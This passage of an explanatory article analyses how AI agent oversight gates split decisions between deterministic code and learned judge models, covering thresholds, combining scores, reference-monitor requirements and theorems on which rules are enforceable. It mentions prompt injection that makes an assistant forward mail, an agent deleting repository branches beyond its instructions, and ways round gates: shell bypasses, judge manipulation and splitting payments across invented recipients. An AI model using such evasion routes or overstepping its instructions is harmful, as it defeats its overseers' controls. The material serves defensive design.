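# Dividing authority between deterministic code and learned judges in AI oversight systems

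## What does it mean for code to decide and a model only to assess?

An AI agent is a language model that acts on someone's behalf through software tools, for example by sending email, editing files, running commands or moving money. The model only produces text. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* explains that a surrounding program gives the model the user's request and a list of available tools, and the model responds with either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run one tool with particular inputs. The program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model has enough information to reply.

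Things can go wrong at any turn of that cycle. In Google Cloud's example, a user asks an assistant to deal with the morning's mail. One message contains instructions planted by a stranger, and the assistant forwards the user's correspondence to an outside address. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of agents that went too far on their own initiative, including one that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. Since nobody can recall a sent email, the natural place for a check is between the model's proposal and the tool's execution. Designs that put a check there differ mainly in what makes the decision.

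### An assistant with three rules

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theoretical study of such checks, follows a single imaginary assistant that makes a good running example. It has one tool for sending email and one for transferring money, and three rules bind it:

- It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient must not exceed a fixed cap per day.
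- Once the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further.

The cap and the revocation are checkable rules, meaning that code can test them exactly from the proposed action and the record of earlier ones. For the cap, code keeps a running total for each recipient and each day. Suppose the cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent a landlord $450 today. Another $80 would make $530, so the code refuses without having to interpret anything. Ray requires that the date come from a trusted clock, since an agent that could change the date could reset the total. For the revocation, code only has to check a single stored fact.

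The personal-data rule is a judged rule, one that turns on meaning. Half of it is exact, because code can look up whether an address is on the list. But no lookup settles whether "the tenant in 4B is back in hospital" counts as personal data. That takes a judge, a learned model that reads the action and returns a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that the action breaks the rule. Someone then has to pick a threshold. In Ray's notation the judge reports a violation when

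s(τ, a) ≥ θ

where a is the proposed action, τ the history before it, s the score and θ the threshold. With θ at 0.5, an email that scores 0.62 counts as a violation and one that scores 0.41 does not.

Either answer can be wrong. A miss is a violating action that gets through, and a false block is a harmless action that the check stops or interrupts. Ray defines the miss rate as a share of the violations and the false-alarm rate as a share of the harmless actions. When violations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false blocks than misses. If 100 of 100,000 emails break the rule, a judge with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate lets 5 bad emails through and holds up 999 good ones. With an imperfect score, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks, and raising it does the reverse. A rule that code can check produces neither kind of error,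 provided the code and its records are correct.

The last piece is the gate, which is non-learned code that allows each proposed action, blocks it or passes it to a person. Ray models a gate as a function of the history, the action and the judges' scores. A model can assess without deciding in the sense that its score is one input to this function, which somebody else wrote.

### Four ways to divide the work

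A model can make the whole decision, leaving code only to enforce it. Google Cloud's semantic governance policies work this way. An administrator writes rules in plain English, and a language model checks each proposed tool call against those rules and what the user asked for, then returns ALLOW or DENY. Ordinary software at the Agent Gateway enforces the verdict by replacing a refused call with a denial message. One of Google Cloud's sample rules forbids automated refunds above $75, and the model is supposed to refuse a refund of $89, though a single comparison in code would apply that rule exactly. The product was still in preview in November 2026, and *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes a Google engineer who warns that a language model's verdicts "may vary".

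At the other extreme, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit lets code decide without any model taking part. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes the toolkit as an open-source layer between an agent and the servers that run its tools. The toolkit's design record *ADR 0004*, dated 26 March 2026, excludes language models from the allow-or-deny step so that outcomes stay reproducible. The developers accept that any nuanced reading of open text must then happen elsewhere, for instance while people draft the rules.

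Code can also make decisions using scores that a model supplies. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) describes a policy engine that does this with decision models, which answer typed questions with probabilities and generate no text. TypeSafe released one called Jev in September 2026, and Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft followed within weeks. Each rule in Beno's engine pairs a description of an action, such as permanently deleting data, with an outcome: allow, block or ask the user. The model returns a probability for each rule, and policy code turns these probabilities into a decision. Beno's tests used a threshold of 0.5. Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper* (2026), a post on the company's community site, proposes the same division for its own decision model, with simple thresholds in code that determine whether to allow, block or escalate.

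Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode that applies fixed rules first and leaves the remaining tool calls to a model. The rules allow edits inside the project folder and tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads. Most shell commands, web requests and other riskier calls go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since 14 August.

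The four arrangements would treat Ray's assistant quite differently.

| Arrangement | What settles the daily cap | What settles "personal data" |
|---|---|---|
| A model decides | The model's reading of the rule | The model's reading of the rule |
| Code decides without a model | An exact test | A cruder exact rule, such as no email at all to unlisted addresses |
| Code decides on scores | An exact test, if the builder writes one beside the scores | A score and a fixed threshold |
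| Code rules first, a model for the rest | An exact test where a fixed rule covers the case, otherwise the model | The model |

Whether code really decides anything in the score-based arrangement is open to question. If an email goes out at a score of 0.48 and is held back at 0.52, the judge has in effect settled the matter, and the gate will miss whatever the judge misses. The code still sets the threshold and what happens above it. It can also apply rules that need no judgment without consulting the judge, so that no score, however low, lifts the cap. Beno's engine does little of this, because it puts every enabled rule to the model.

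### A veto is not a permission

"Deciding" covers two distinct powers, stopping an action and allowing one. A veto is the power to stop an action regardless of any other component's output, but it does not include the power to allow one.

Claude Code has both vetoes and permissions. A deny rule is a veto. An administrator can write one to block an action before the classifier sees it, and Anthropic states in its documentation that nothing can override it. An action that no deny rule matches may still go to the classifier, which Anthropic calls "a second gate". An allow rule is a permission, and the actions it covers skip the classifier. Anthropic warns that even a narrow allow rule can let a destructive argument through without the classifier checking it, and auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules for that reason.

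Adding a veto to a gate can only shrink the set of actions that pass, with some added false blocks, while adding a permission that skips later checks can only enlarge it. This holds for one proposed action at a time. A blocked agent may go on to propose something else, which Ray discusses at length. Beno's rules reflect the asymmetry. A block or ask rule matches if any part of a tool call is hazardous, while an allow rule matches only if the entire call falls within its scope. A command that lists a folder and then deletes it should therefore match the deletion rule rather than pass as read-only inspection.

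A model can also have veto power. Google Cloud's judge can refuse a call that the ordinary access controls permit, but it does not override those controls, so it cannot allow a call that they forbid.

### Deterministic is not the same as correct

A deterministic gate returns the same decision whenever it receives the same inputs, but that decision can still be wrong. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a user who wants to approve every upload of code adds a rule that asks for confirmation of commands beginning with "git push". Whenever Claude Code writes the command with an option between those two words, the rule does not match and no prompt appears.

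Code that acts on a model's score can still make the wrong decision. Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Decision Models*, an evaluation of eleven model configurations, observe that "A legal output can still be incorrect." For example, a judge can return a valid score of 0.03 for an email full of medical records, and the gate will send it. The code is repeatable, but the model's scores may not be. When Beno sent identical requests to two hosted models two weeks apart, the share of violations they caught changed by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points. A gate that treats equal scores equally may therefore still treat the same email differently from one month to the next.

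### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for such checks for half a century. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel that advised the US Air Force on computers whose users held different security clearances. The panel worried less about outsiders than about a malicious user with legitimate access, who could write programs to attack the operating system. To counter this threat, it proposed the reference monitor, a single mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

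Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism. It must be tamper proof, because a check that the user can alter protects nothing. It must always run, because any exempt program becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. The more detailed companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), equates this last requirement with being capable of proof.

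These conditions were hard for the machines of the day to meet. Anderson's example is GCOS III, an operating system that ran mostly with the hardware's memory check suspended, which broke the requirement that the check always run. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse. In an AI system, the agent corresponds to Anderson's untrusted program, the tools correspond to files and devices, and the gate is the candidate for the monitor.

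The easiest way to restrain an agent is to write the rule into its prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies Anderson's requirements to that practice and concludes that it meets none of them. The model may not follow the rule, so the check does not always run. The rule reaches the model in the same stream of text as emails and web pages, and text planted there can override it, so it is not tamper-proof. Nobody can verify the rule either, because its effect depends on the behaviour of a neural network, which nobody can inspect. The paper bases its argument on where enforcement takes place and reports no attack success rates. A prompt rule might hold nearly all the time and still fail Anderson's requirements, because they call for a rule that people can rely on even when the model does not cooperate.

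Li and colleagues call moving the check out of the agent "necessary but not sufficient". They tested three command-line coding agents and found that a file write refused by the file tool could still go through the shell, so a check outside the model covers only the path it sits on. They also object that a monitor which is itself a model, even outside the agent, still reads text the agent controls, because the agent writes the proposed action.

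Being outside the agent and being non-learned are therefore separate properties. Google Cloud's judge and Claude Code's classifier are outside the agent, but both are learned. Anthropic reduces the classifier's exposure by hiding the agent's own messages and tool results from it. The classifier still sees the user's messages and the bare tool calls, and the agent wrote those calls. The judge behind a score-based gate is in the same position. The code around that judge is easier to trust, because a routine that adds up transfers and compares numbers with thresholds can be short enough to verify. Li and colleagues grade any monitor whose correctness depends on a model as only partly verifiable. By that standard, a gate could serve as a full reference monitor for the assistant's cap and its revocation rule. For the personal-data rule, it could guarantee that every email to an unlisted address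 gets a score and that a high score stops the email, but not that the score is right.

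## How does a gate turn a model's scores into a decision?

Suppose Ray's imaginary assistant tries to send a plumber this email: "The tenant in 4B is back in hospital, so let yourself in on Thursday." The plumber is not on the approved list. The gate must complete several steps before the email can be sent, and most of them don't require a model.

### One email, step by step

The gate must receive a tool call before the tool does. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which a sidecar, a small program that runs beside each agent, intercepts every outward action, including tool calls, file access and writes to memory. The sidecar gets its rules, thresholds and list of approved judge models from a control plane that the agent cannot reach. The control plane takes no part in individual decisions.

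Code then splits the call into fields, here the tool, the recipient and the body. It adds facts that the agent must not supply itself, such as the date and the record of earlier actions. An email call already arrives in fields, but a shell command is a single line of text, and there are many ways to write the same deletion. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that first rewrites each shell command into a standard form, without running any of it. The checker also keeps the original wording so that later tests can examine both.

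Next, the gate applies the rules that code can check. If the user has revoked access, the gate blocks the email and stops. Otherwise, code looks up the plumber's address, which isn't on the approved list. If it were, the personal-data rule wouldn't apply and the gate would have no reason to consult a judge. Tran and colleagues use a router to make this choice. It sends each action either to fixed rules or to a model, depending on the type of action, the sensitivity of the resource and the level of risk.

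The plumber's address is not on the list, so the decision now depends on what the email means, and more rules would not help much. In *AgentTrust*, a study of a similar layered checker, Yang (2026) points out that a routine upload and a theft can use the same command and differ only in destination or content. When Yang added a pack of rules for cloud systems, accuracy on unseen test actions rose from 48% to 56%, but it did not change in the categories where the answer depends on intent.

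The gate therefore sends the judge a few narrow questions, such as whether the text reveals anything about a person's health, whether the recipient could work out who that person is, and whether the text contains bank or card details. It sends the email in a separate field labeled as untrusted material to assess, because an attacker may have influenced the agent that wrote it, and the text may contain instructions aimed at the judge. However, the judge may ignore the label, just as an agent may ignore a rule in its prompt.

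Suppose the judge returns 0.93, 0.81 and 0.02. The builder has defined personal data as either a private detail about an identifiable person or a set of account details, and has set the threshold for each question at 0.5. The first two scores, for health and identity, both exceed the threshold, so the rule applies and requires a block.

The user may also have told the gate to ask before any message to a tradesperson and to allow messages about repairs. Both rules match this email, as does the personal-data rule, and the three call for different outcomes. A cautious gate ranks block over ask and ask over allow, so it blocks the email. If allow ranked first, the repairs rule would override the personal-data rule, which would no longer be a veto.

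The email tool never runs. In Ray's model, the gate replaces the action with a no-op, an action with no outside effect. Finally, the gate writes a record. CARE's record holds the standardised command, its parsed structure, each component score and the provisional decision. For the email, a useful record would hold the questions, the scores and the thresholds. It would also hold the judge's version, because a later version may score the same text differently.

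### The gate as a function

Ray's formal definition compresses all of this into one line:

g : (A \ {⊥})\* × A × [0,1]^m → {allow, block, sub(a′)}

A is the set of possible actions and ⊥ is the no-op. The gate g takes the history of actions that have taken effect, the proposed action, and m scores between 0 and 1. It must return one of three decisions before the action happens, because the action may be irreversible.

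The history contains only actions that had an effect, so it omits blocked emails. A gate that follows the definition exactly therefore treats the fifth rewording of a blocked email the same way it treated the first. A builder who wants the gate to become stricter after repeated refusals has to add a count of refusals to its inputs.

The outcome sub(a′) means that the gate runs a different action, a′, in place of the proposed one. Tran and colleagues' design includes one such substitution, redaction, which here would cut the clause about the hospital and send the rest. Ray shows how much substitution can reduce the loss from wrongly stopped emails. Suppose the gate wrongly stops 5% of harmless emails, and the user loses a fifth as much from a redacted email as from a blocked one. If the gate redacts instead of blocking, the expected loss per harmless email falls from 0.05 to at most 0.01.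 This reduction requires a safe rewrite to exist each time, and the redacted email must also satisfy the rules.

Ray has no separate symbol for asking a person and treats it as a kind of substitution, assuming that the person always returns a safe action. Ray makes no claim about people who sometimes approve the wrong thing. This leaves a gap between theory and practice, because most gates that people build rely on "ask" a good deal.

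The definition also assumes that all m scores arrive, but a real judge can time out, crash or return something the code cannot read. A gate that fails closed blocks when this happens. If the gate blocks whenever any score is high, the builder can make it fail closed by replacing a missing score with 1. This may not work if the gate adds the scores, because a single 1 may not lift the total over the threshold. Leaving the missing score out is worse, because that counts it as 0. It is safer to check for missing scores before doing any arithmetic.

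CARE fails closed only in part. If it cannot parse a command and the text contains high-risk elements, it denies the command before computing a total. If the text contains no such elements, the command goes on to the remaining checks. If the email assistant failed closed, an hour-long outage of the judge would stop all mail to unlisted addresses. Mail to listed addresses would continue, because no judge reviews it.

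### Block if any judge flags

The simplest way to combine scores is to give each its own threshold and block if any one reaches it. Suppose two judges both look for personal data. Judge A misses 10% of the violating emails and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Judge B misses 20% and wrongly flags 3%. A violating email now gets out only if both judges miss it, while a harmless email stops if either judge is wrong about it. With β for a judge's miss rate and α for its false-block rate, Ray's bounds for two judges are:

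max(0, β₁ + β₂ − 1) ≤ combined miss rate ≤ min(β₁, β₂)

max(α₁, α₂) ≤ combined false-block rate ≤ min(1, α₁ + α₂)

Here the combined miss rate lies between 0 and 0.10, and the combined false-block rate between 0.03 and 0.05. Out of 100 violating emails, A misses 10 and B misses 20, and anywhere from none to all of A's 10 could be among B's 20.

| Overlap between the two judges' errors | Violating emails that both miss, out of 100 | Harmless emails that either flags, out of 1,000 |
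|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 10 | 30 |
| What independence would give | 2 | about 49 |
| None | 0 | 50 |

Multiplying the judges' miss rates (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%) gives the correct combined miss rate only if their errors are independent, and there is often little reason to expect that. Two judges built on the same underlying model, or trained on similar examples, will probably miss many of the same emails. If B also misses eight of the ten emails that A misses, the combined miss rate is 8% instead of 2%.

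The judges' errors can also overlap to different degrees on violating and harmless emails. In the worst case, the judges miss the same violations but raise false alarms on different harmless emails. Adding B to A then leaves the miss rate at 10% and raises the false-block rate from 2% to 5%, so the user pays for a second judge that catches no more violations and causes more interruptions. Ray proves that two judges can behave this way, but their separate error rates aren't enough to tell whether they do. Someone has to run both on the same labelled violations and count the ones that both miss.

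The bound on misses counts only judges that check for violations of the same rule. A judge that checks for bank details would catch a leaked diagnosis only through a false alarm. So if a builder adds ten questions about ten different rules, each with a false-block rate of 1%, the combined false-block rate can reach 10%, while each rule still has only one judge checking for violations.

A gate could instead block an email only when both judges flag it, which would reduce false blocks but increase misses. With the same two judges, the false-block rate would be at most 2%, and the miss rate would be between 20% and 30%.

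### Adding the scores up

CARE combines its evidence by addition. It computes four signals for each shell command, all between 0 and 1: how dangerous that kind of command is, how sensitive the files it touches are, whether it matches any of 139 known risky patterns, and whether its structure looks suspicious. The total is

score(c) = w₁·s_sem + w₂·s_path + w₃·s_pat + w₄·δ_struct

where the weights are not negative and sum to one. There are two thresholds. CARE allows a command whose total is below the lower one and denies a command whose total reaches the upper one. Commands in between mostly go to a language model, which sees the command and the evidence and answers allow or deny.

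This differs slightly from the email example because none of the four signals comes from a learned model. The formula would work just as well on judges' scores, but the total would not automatically be a probability. Liu and colleagues call theirs "an auditable risk heuristic, not a learned probability", so a total of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of such commands are dangerous.

In a test on 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands, CARE stopped 167 of the dangerous commands and 3 of the safe ones. Its weights and thresholds had been set on a separate set of 1,313 commands. With the language model switched off and the whole middle band blocked, CARE stopped the same 167 dangerous commands and 6 safe ones. When it was on, the model examined only 23 commands and released three harmless file transfers that would otherwise have been blocked, a difference too small to be statistically significant. When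 the same model judged every command on its own, it stopped 148 dangerous commands and 37 safe ones.

All 53 dangerous commands that CARE missed had totals below the lower threshold, so they never reached the language model, and using a more capable model in the middle band would not have caught any of them.

When a gate adds weighted scores, low scores can dilute a high one. With four equal weights and a lower threshold of 0.3, a command that scores 1.0 for the files it touches and 0 on everything else has a total of 0.25, so it runs. CARE partly remedies this by denying commands that show certain strong signals, such as writing to a protected file, without consulting the model. But it applies those overrides only to commands that are already in the middle band.

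The weights may not suit other kinds of attack either. On a collection of published exploit snippets, CARE had an F1 of 66.3, while a plain list of 22 patterns had 81.5. F1 combines the share of dangerous commands a checker catches and the share of its alarms that are correct into a score out of 100.

### The highest risk, with doubt as a separate limit

Taking the maximum avoids dilution. Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, propose this for a slightly different decision, namely which permissions an agent should get for a whole task. Every tool has a fixed risk score out of 10. A language model reads the task, lists the permissions it needs, reports the highest risk among the tools and estimates its own uncertainty between 0 and 1. The request goes to a person if

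R > θ_risk or v > θ_uncertainty

where R is the highest risk and v the uncertainty. Otherwise the system approves it.

In their example, an agent that responds to security incidents requests permission to change a firewall, with a risk of 9.5, and restore a database, with a risk of 7.0. The highest risk is above the limit of 8.0, and the model's uncertainty of 0.75 is above the limit of 0.6. Exceeding either limit would send the request to a person. A sales agent that reads new leads and posts a count gets its permissions at once because its highest risk is 3.0 and the uncertainty is 0.10, both under the limits.

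If the incident agent also asked for a harmless tool with a risk of 2.0, the average of the three scores would be about 6.2, below the threshold, but the maximum would still be 9.5. When all the scores share one threshold, stopping a request if the maximum exceeds it is the same as stopping the request if any score does. Fleming and colleagues add a limit on uncertainty, which catches requests that a judge scores as low in risk but with high uncertainty.

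The paper is a proposal without experiments. It has the language model compute the maximum, which seems odd because ordinary code could do so without error once it has the list of tools. Estimating uncertainty is harder. Fleming and colleagues suggest running the judge several times, or running several judges, and measuring how much the answers differ. This would detect a judge whose answers vary, but not one that makes the same mistake every time.

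Yang's AgentTrust does nothing further when the judge is unsure, whereas the previous design sends the request to a person. Fixed rules give a first verdict, and the judge can make it stricter only when it is confident. It can raise the verdict to a warning or a review by a person, but not to an outright block. On 630 test actions, adding the judge cut the miss rate from 6.1% to 0.9% and left the false-alarm rate at 2.1%. Yang's choice interrupts people less, but an attacker who can make the judge unsure then has only the fixed rules to get past, so it looks like the riskier default where the rules are weak.

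### Many narrow questions or one verdict

Separate scores show a reviewer which of the judge's answers to dispute. The judge gave this email 0.93 for health information, 0.81 for an identifiable person and 0.02 for account details. A reviewer who thinks "the tenant in 4B" would not identify anyone to a plumber can dispute the second score. Asking only whether the email is allowed would remove the need to combine scores, but the judge might return 0.62, and nobody could tell from that number whether the problem was the hospital, the flat number or something the judge had misread.

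A builder can also test each question separately. They can collect examples of health information and measure that question alone, or remove one signal and see what changes, which isn't possible with a single overall verdict. Liu and colleagues ran the removal test on CARE's fixed signals. Removing the signal for the kind of command lowered F1 from 85.0 to 58.3, while removing the structural signal lowered it by less than two points.

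TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, the documentation for a model that answers such questions, recommends splitting any question that weighs several factors into separate questions and combining the answers in code. The developer can then adjust a coefficient instead of rewriting a prompt when priorities change.

Older evidence supports combining ratings by formula. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies and found that fixed formulas predicted human health and behaviour about 10% more accurately, on average, than human assessors. The result may not carry over to AI oversight, because those studies compared formulas with people, not language models, and because an agent under an attacker's control may write text designed to distort the ratings.

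Narrow questions also have drawbacks. A list of them can leave something out, and the omission won't be visible in the scores. If the judge answers each question separately, no answer will reflect a combination of details, such as a street, a job and an age that together identify someone, unless the builder included a question about combinations. And a reader still can't tell which words produced a score of 0.93 for health information.

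### Models built to return scores

A chatbot can serve as the judge, but it returns text, so code has to extract the number. Decision models remove that step. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), TypeSafe's founder describes the company's model, Jev, as a function call that takes in unstructured information and returns "typed probabilistic decisions". Almeida reports that it responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds.

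A developer sends Jev a block of information, such as the proposed email and its recipient, with any number of typed questions. Jev evaluates the questions in parallel and in isolation, so one answer cannot influence another. TypeSafe AI lists three types of question. For a choice question, Jev picks one option from a list, and for a score question, it rates the information against a rubric. Both return probabilities and a measure of confidence. A yes-or-no question returns a single number between 0 and 1 for whether a statement is true. That number is well suited to a threshold, but it has no separate confidence value. A builder who wanted a limit on uncertainty like Fleming and colleagues' would have to phrase the question as a choice or get an uncertainty estimate elsewhere.

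In *Release*, a note on software that connects to OpenAI's Decisions API, Willison (2026) found the API's interface very similar to Jev's, with the same three question types plus image input. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), one request can now include up to 400 questions, and the monitoring company Datadog uses the service to score the risk of shell commands that agents write. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) lists verification and workflow control among the model's intended uses.

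Almeida writes that Jev "can't hallucinate", which is true in the sense that the model can only return answers the developer has defined. A gate therefore won't be missing scores because of malformed replies, though it may be missing them because of outages. This restriction doesn't make the scores accurate, so their accuracy has to be measured.

The format also does not expand what the model can work out. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reports that TypeSafe's documentation rules out counting, arithmetic and comparing dates. The assistant's daily cap requires comparing dates and doing arithmetic, so it has to stay in code.

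## What security does a veto held by code buy?

Keeping the daily cap in code ensures correct arithmetic and also limits the damage an attacker can do. Suppose an attacker takes over the email and payments assistant completely and also makes its judge return 0 for every email. Transfers to the landlord still stop at $500 a day, and the assistant can't send any money after the user revokes access. Persuasion can't change either limit because no model takes part in the checks.

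### The floor, premise by premise

This protection follows from three premises:

- Every action passes through the gate before it takes effect.
- The agent cannot alter the gate, its rules or its records.
- The code applies its rules correctly.

If the premises all hold, every action that takes effect is one that the rules permitted at that moment. The agent may propose anything and the judge may return any score, but neither can add to the actions the rules permit, so nothing worse can happen than the worst thing the rules allow. The premises are essentially Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, and the guarantee is lost if any of them fails. The shell workaround that Li and colleagues found shows how easily an action can bypass a gate.

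*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a formal version of the argument. In its example, an agent searches a client's website for security holes. A contract lists the servers the agent may contact, permits only two read-only types of web request, limits it to 10,000 requests and names the one place where it may send reports. A monitor checks each proposed request against these terms and the record of earlier requests. If a page on the client's site redirects the agent to another company's server, the monitor blocks the follow-up request because that server is not on the list. If the agent follows hidden instructions on a page and tries to send its findings to a stranger, the monitor blocks that request too.

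The theorem is short:

Run_C(P) ⊨ C, for every finite P

Here P is any sequence of proposals, C is the contract, and Run_C(P) is the sequence of actions that take effect after the monitor removes the ones it refuses. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". The proof takes one proposal at a time, starting from an empty record, which breaks no terms. If the monitor refuses the next proposal, the record doesn't change. If the monitor allows it, the proposal has passed every test against that record, so the longer record also satisfies the contract. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chose its proposals, so the result also covers an agent deliberately trying to break the contract.

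The minimum security that code guarantees can still be very low. Ray's cap applies to each recipient separately, so an attacker who controlled the assistant could send $500 to each of 200 invented recipients, $100,000 in a day, without breaking it. A limit on the total or a fixed list of payees would prevent this, and code can check either one exactly. The only comparable fix for the personal-data rule is to refuse all mail to unlisted addresses. Among the actions that code permits, safety depends entirely on the judge.

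### What a judge may add and what it may lift

A judge whose only power is to veto actions cannot permit anything that the code forbids, even if the judge is corrupted. A corrupted judge may still block so much that the assistant becomes useless.

A block by the judge can, however, make a later action possible. If the judge blocks a $450 transfer to the landlord, the running total stays at zero, and the code will later allow a $500 transfer that it would otherwise have refused. The cap still holds because the code checks each transfer against what the assistant has actually sent. In a related result, David and colleagues prove that any history that satisfies a stricter contract also satisfies the looser one it tightens, provided that both count costs and data flows in the same way. A company could therefore let each department add restrictions without rechecking the company's own.

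If the builder lets the judge waive the cap in an emergency, however, anyone who can convince the judge that there is one can exceed the cap. The cap is then only as strong as the judge. In general, if the judge may excuse actions in some set X, an attacker who controls the judge can take any action in C ∪ X, where C is the set the code already allows. The builder can limit the damage by having code define X. If the code lets the judge raise the cap to at most $1,000, the worst case rises from $500 to $1,000.

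Blocking an action can also cause harm. If a judge wrongly stops the user's rent payment, the user may lose their flat, and no rule about what the assistant must *not* do will prevent that.

### Which rules code can enforce exactly

A gate can block an action but cannot make the agent take one. It therefore suits rules where an identifiable action causes the violation and nothing that happens later can undo it. Theorists call such a rule a safety property. Every violation of a safety property has a finite bad prefix, which is an initial sequence of events after which the rule stays broken whatever follows.

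Ray's Theorem 1 says exactly which rules a gate can enforce when every fact it consults is correct. For any rule P that permits at least one history,

a gate can enforce P ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[𝒯; Π]

Good(P) is the set of finite histories that contain no violation yet. RA[𝒯; Π] is the class of history sets that a certain type of simple machine can recognise. The machine has finitely many states, a fixed number of storage slots, and counters it can keep separately for each recipient or other key. 𝒯 is the set of comparisons it may make, and Π is the set of exact yes-or-no facts it may check, such as whether an address is on the approved list.

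Here, a gate enforces a rule only if the actions that take effect never break it, whatever the agent proposes, and the gate doesn't block or change any proposals when the agent's proposals comply. One direction of the proof constructs such a gate, which runs the machine alongside the agent and refuses any action that would take the machine into a violating state. For the other direction, suppose P is not a safety property. Then there is some endless forbidden history that could still turn out to comply after any finite number of steps. A gate that never interferes with compliant behaviour must allow each step, and therefore the whole forbidden history.

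| Rule | Action that breaks it | What code must store or know | Can a gate enforce it exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily cap per recipient | The transfer that takes the total over the cap | A running total for each recipient and day | Yes |
| Nothing sent after revocation | Any later message or transfer | One stored fact | Yes |
| No personal data to unlisted addresses | The email itself | The list, plus an exact answer to "is this personal data?" | Only with that exact answer |
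| Every payment is eventually confirmed | None | Nothing would be enough | No |

The personal-data rule has the right form for the theorem, since a single email can break it and a sent email can't be recalled. But the theorem also requires knowing exactly whether an email breaks the rule. A judge's score only estimates this, so the theorem doesn't apply when the code relies on a judge. Refusing all mail to unlisted addresses would prevent every violation but would also stop harmless mail, so it does not count as enforcement in Ray's sense.

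The payment rule fails for a different reason. After a payment, a confirmation always remains possible. The agent may never confirm a payment that the gate allows, but blocking the payment would also stop an agent that would have confirmed it. Ray notes that a monitor could enforce the rule if it could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but a gate that must decide immediately can't do this. A builder can settle for a nearby safety property, such as no second payment until the first is confirmed, which leaves at most one payment unconfirmed at a time.

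### Mistakes in the rules themselves

The floor argument is that the code follows its rules, but this gives little protection if the rules contain a mistake. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows how easily a harmless-looking edit can introduce one. An agent may delete file A once and file B once. The policy lists a single-use permission for B, followed by one for A, and the gate uses the first one that fits. An administrator then widens the B permission to cover either file. Although this edit only added permissions, an agent that deletes A first now uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, which is a legitimate part of its task. It can instead delete A a second time, which the policy was meant to forbid.

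Ray's Theorem 6 shows that no program can check every set of rules in advance for such mistakes, or even determine in every case whether a rule can ever be triggered. The theorem applies once rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether either is zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program. Ray converts each program into a rule set that reaches its violating state exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program halts. The gate can still apply the rules to an action quickly.

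Theorem 7 gives a family of rules for which the analysis is decidable. Counters may only go up, each test compares one counter with a fixed number, and a rule about one recipient may not use another recipient's counters. The assistant's cap and its revocation rule both qualify. Once a total has passed the cap, the exact amount no longer matters, so an analyser can treat all larger totals as one case. It also needs to examine only one representative recipient, however many there are. The analysis is then in PSPACE, so the memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the rule set, though the time may grow faster. Letting rules compare one counter with another can make the analysis undecidable again, even if every counter only goes up.

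Shivakumar and colleagues check edits to a policy instead of the whole policy, confirming that every sequence of calls the old version allowed still works under the new one. On 51 edits they wrote as tests, the checks certified all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that broke it. But an edit that preserves existing work can still be unsafe. In a task that was supposed to send a report once, an edit that raised the limit on sends passed the check and permitted a second send.

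### When the action is a program

Many agents can write and run code, so a gate may have to determine what an arbitrary program will do, not just whether a transfer exceeds a cap. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can be both a sound and a complete guardrail against the class of programs that behave the same way as a given dangerous program, however they are written. A sound guardrail blocks every program in that class, and a complete one blocks nothing outside it.

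The proof uses Rice's theorem. A guardrail with both properties would decide, for any program, whether it belongs to the class. The theorem shows that no algorithm can do this when the class is defined by a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. A longer list of forbidden programs doesn't help, because the same program can be written in infinitely many ways. A list of approved tools doesn't help either if it includes an interpreter, because the interpreter can be given the dangerous program as input. A language model is also an algorithm, so the same limit applies to a judge used as the guardrail.

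Franco and Gershenson take seriously the objection that real computers have finite time and memory. A checker can decide by simulation whether two programs behave the same, if that means giving the same answers within a fixed number of steps. But it misses a copy of the dangerous program that wastes that many steps before it starts. The simulation may also take too long to be useful.

The theorem limits gates less than the paper's title suggests. It applies only to perfect checking in every case and doesn't determine how often a given checker errs. It doesn't affect the daily cap, because the gate can add up transfers without predicting what any program will do. A builder can also give up completeness and refuse to run unfamiliar programs. Or the gate can let the program run in isolation and check each file change and network request it attempts, so that it doesn't have to predict the program's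 behavior from its code.

### What the proofs take on trust

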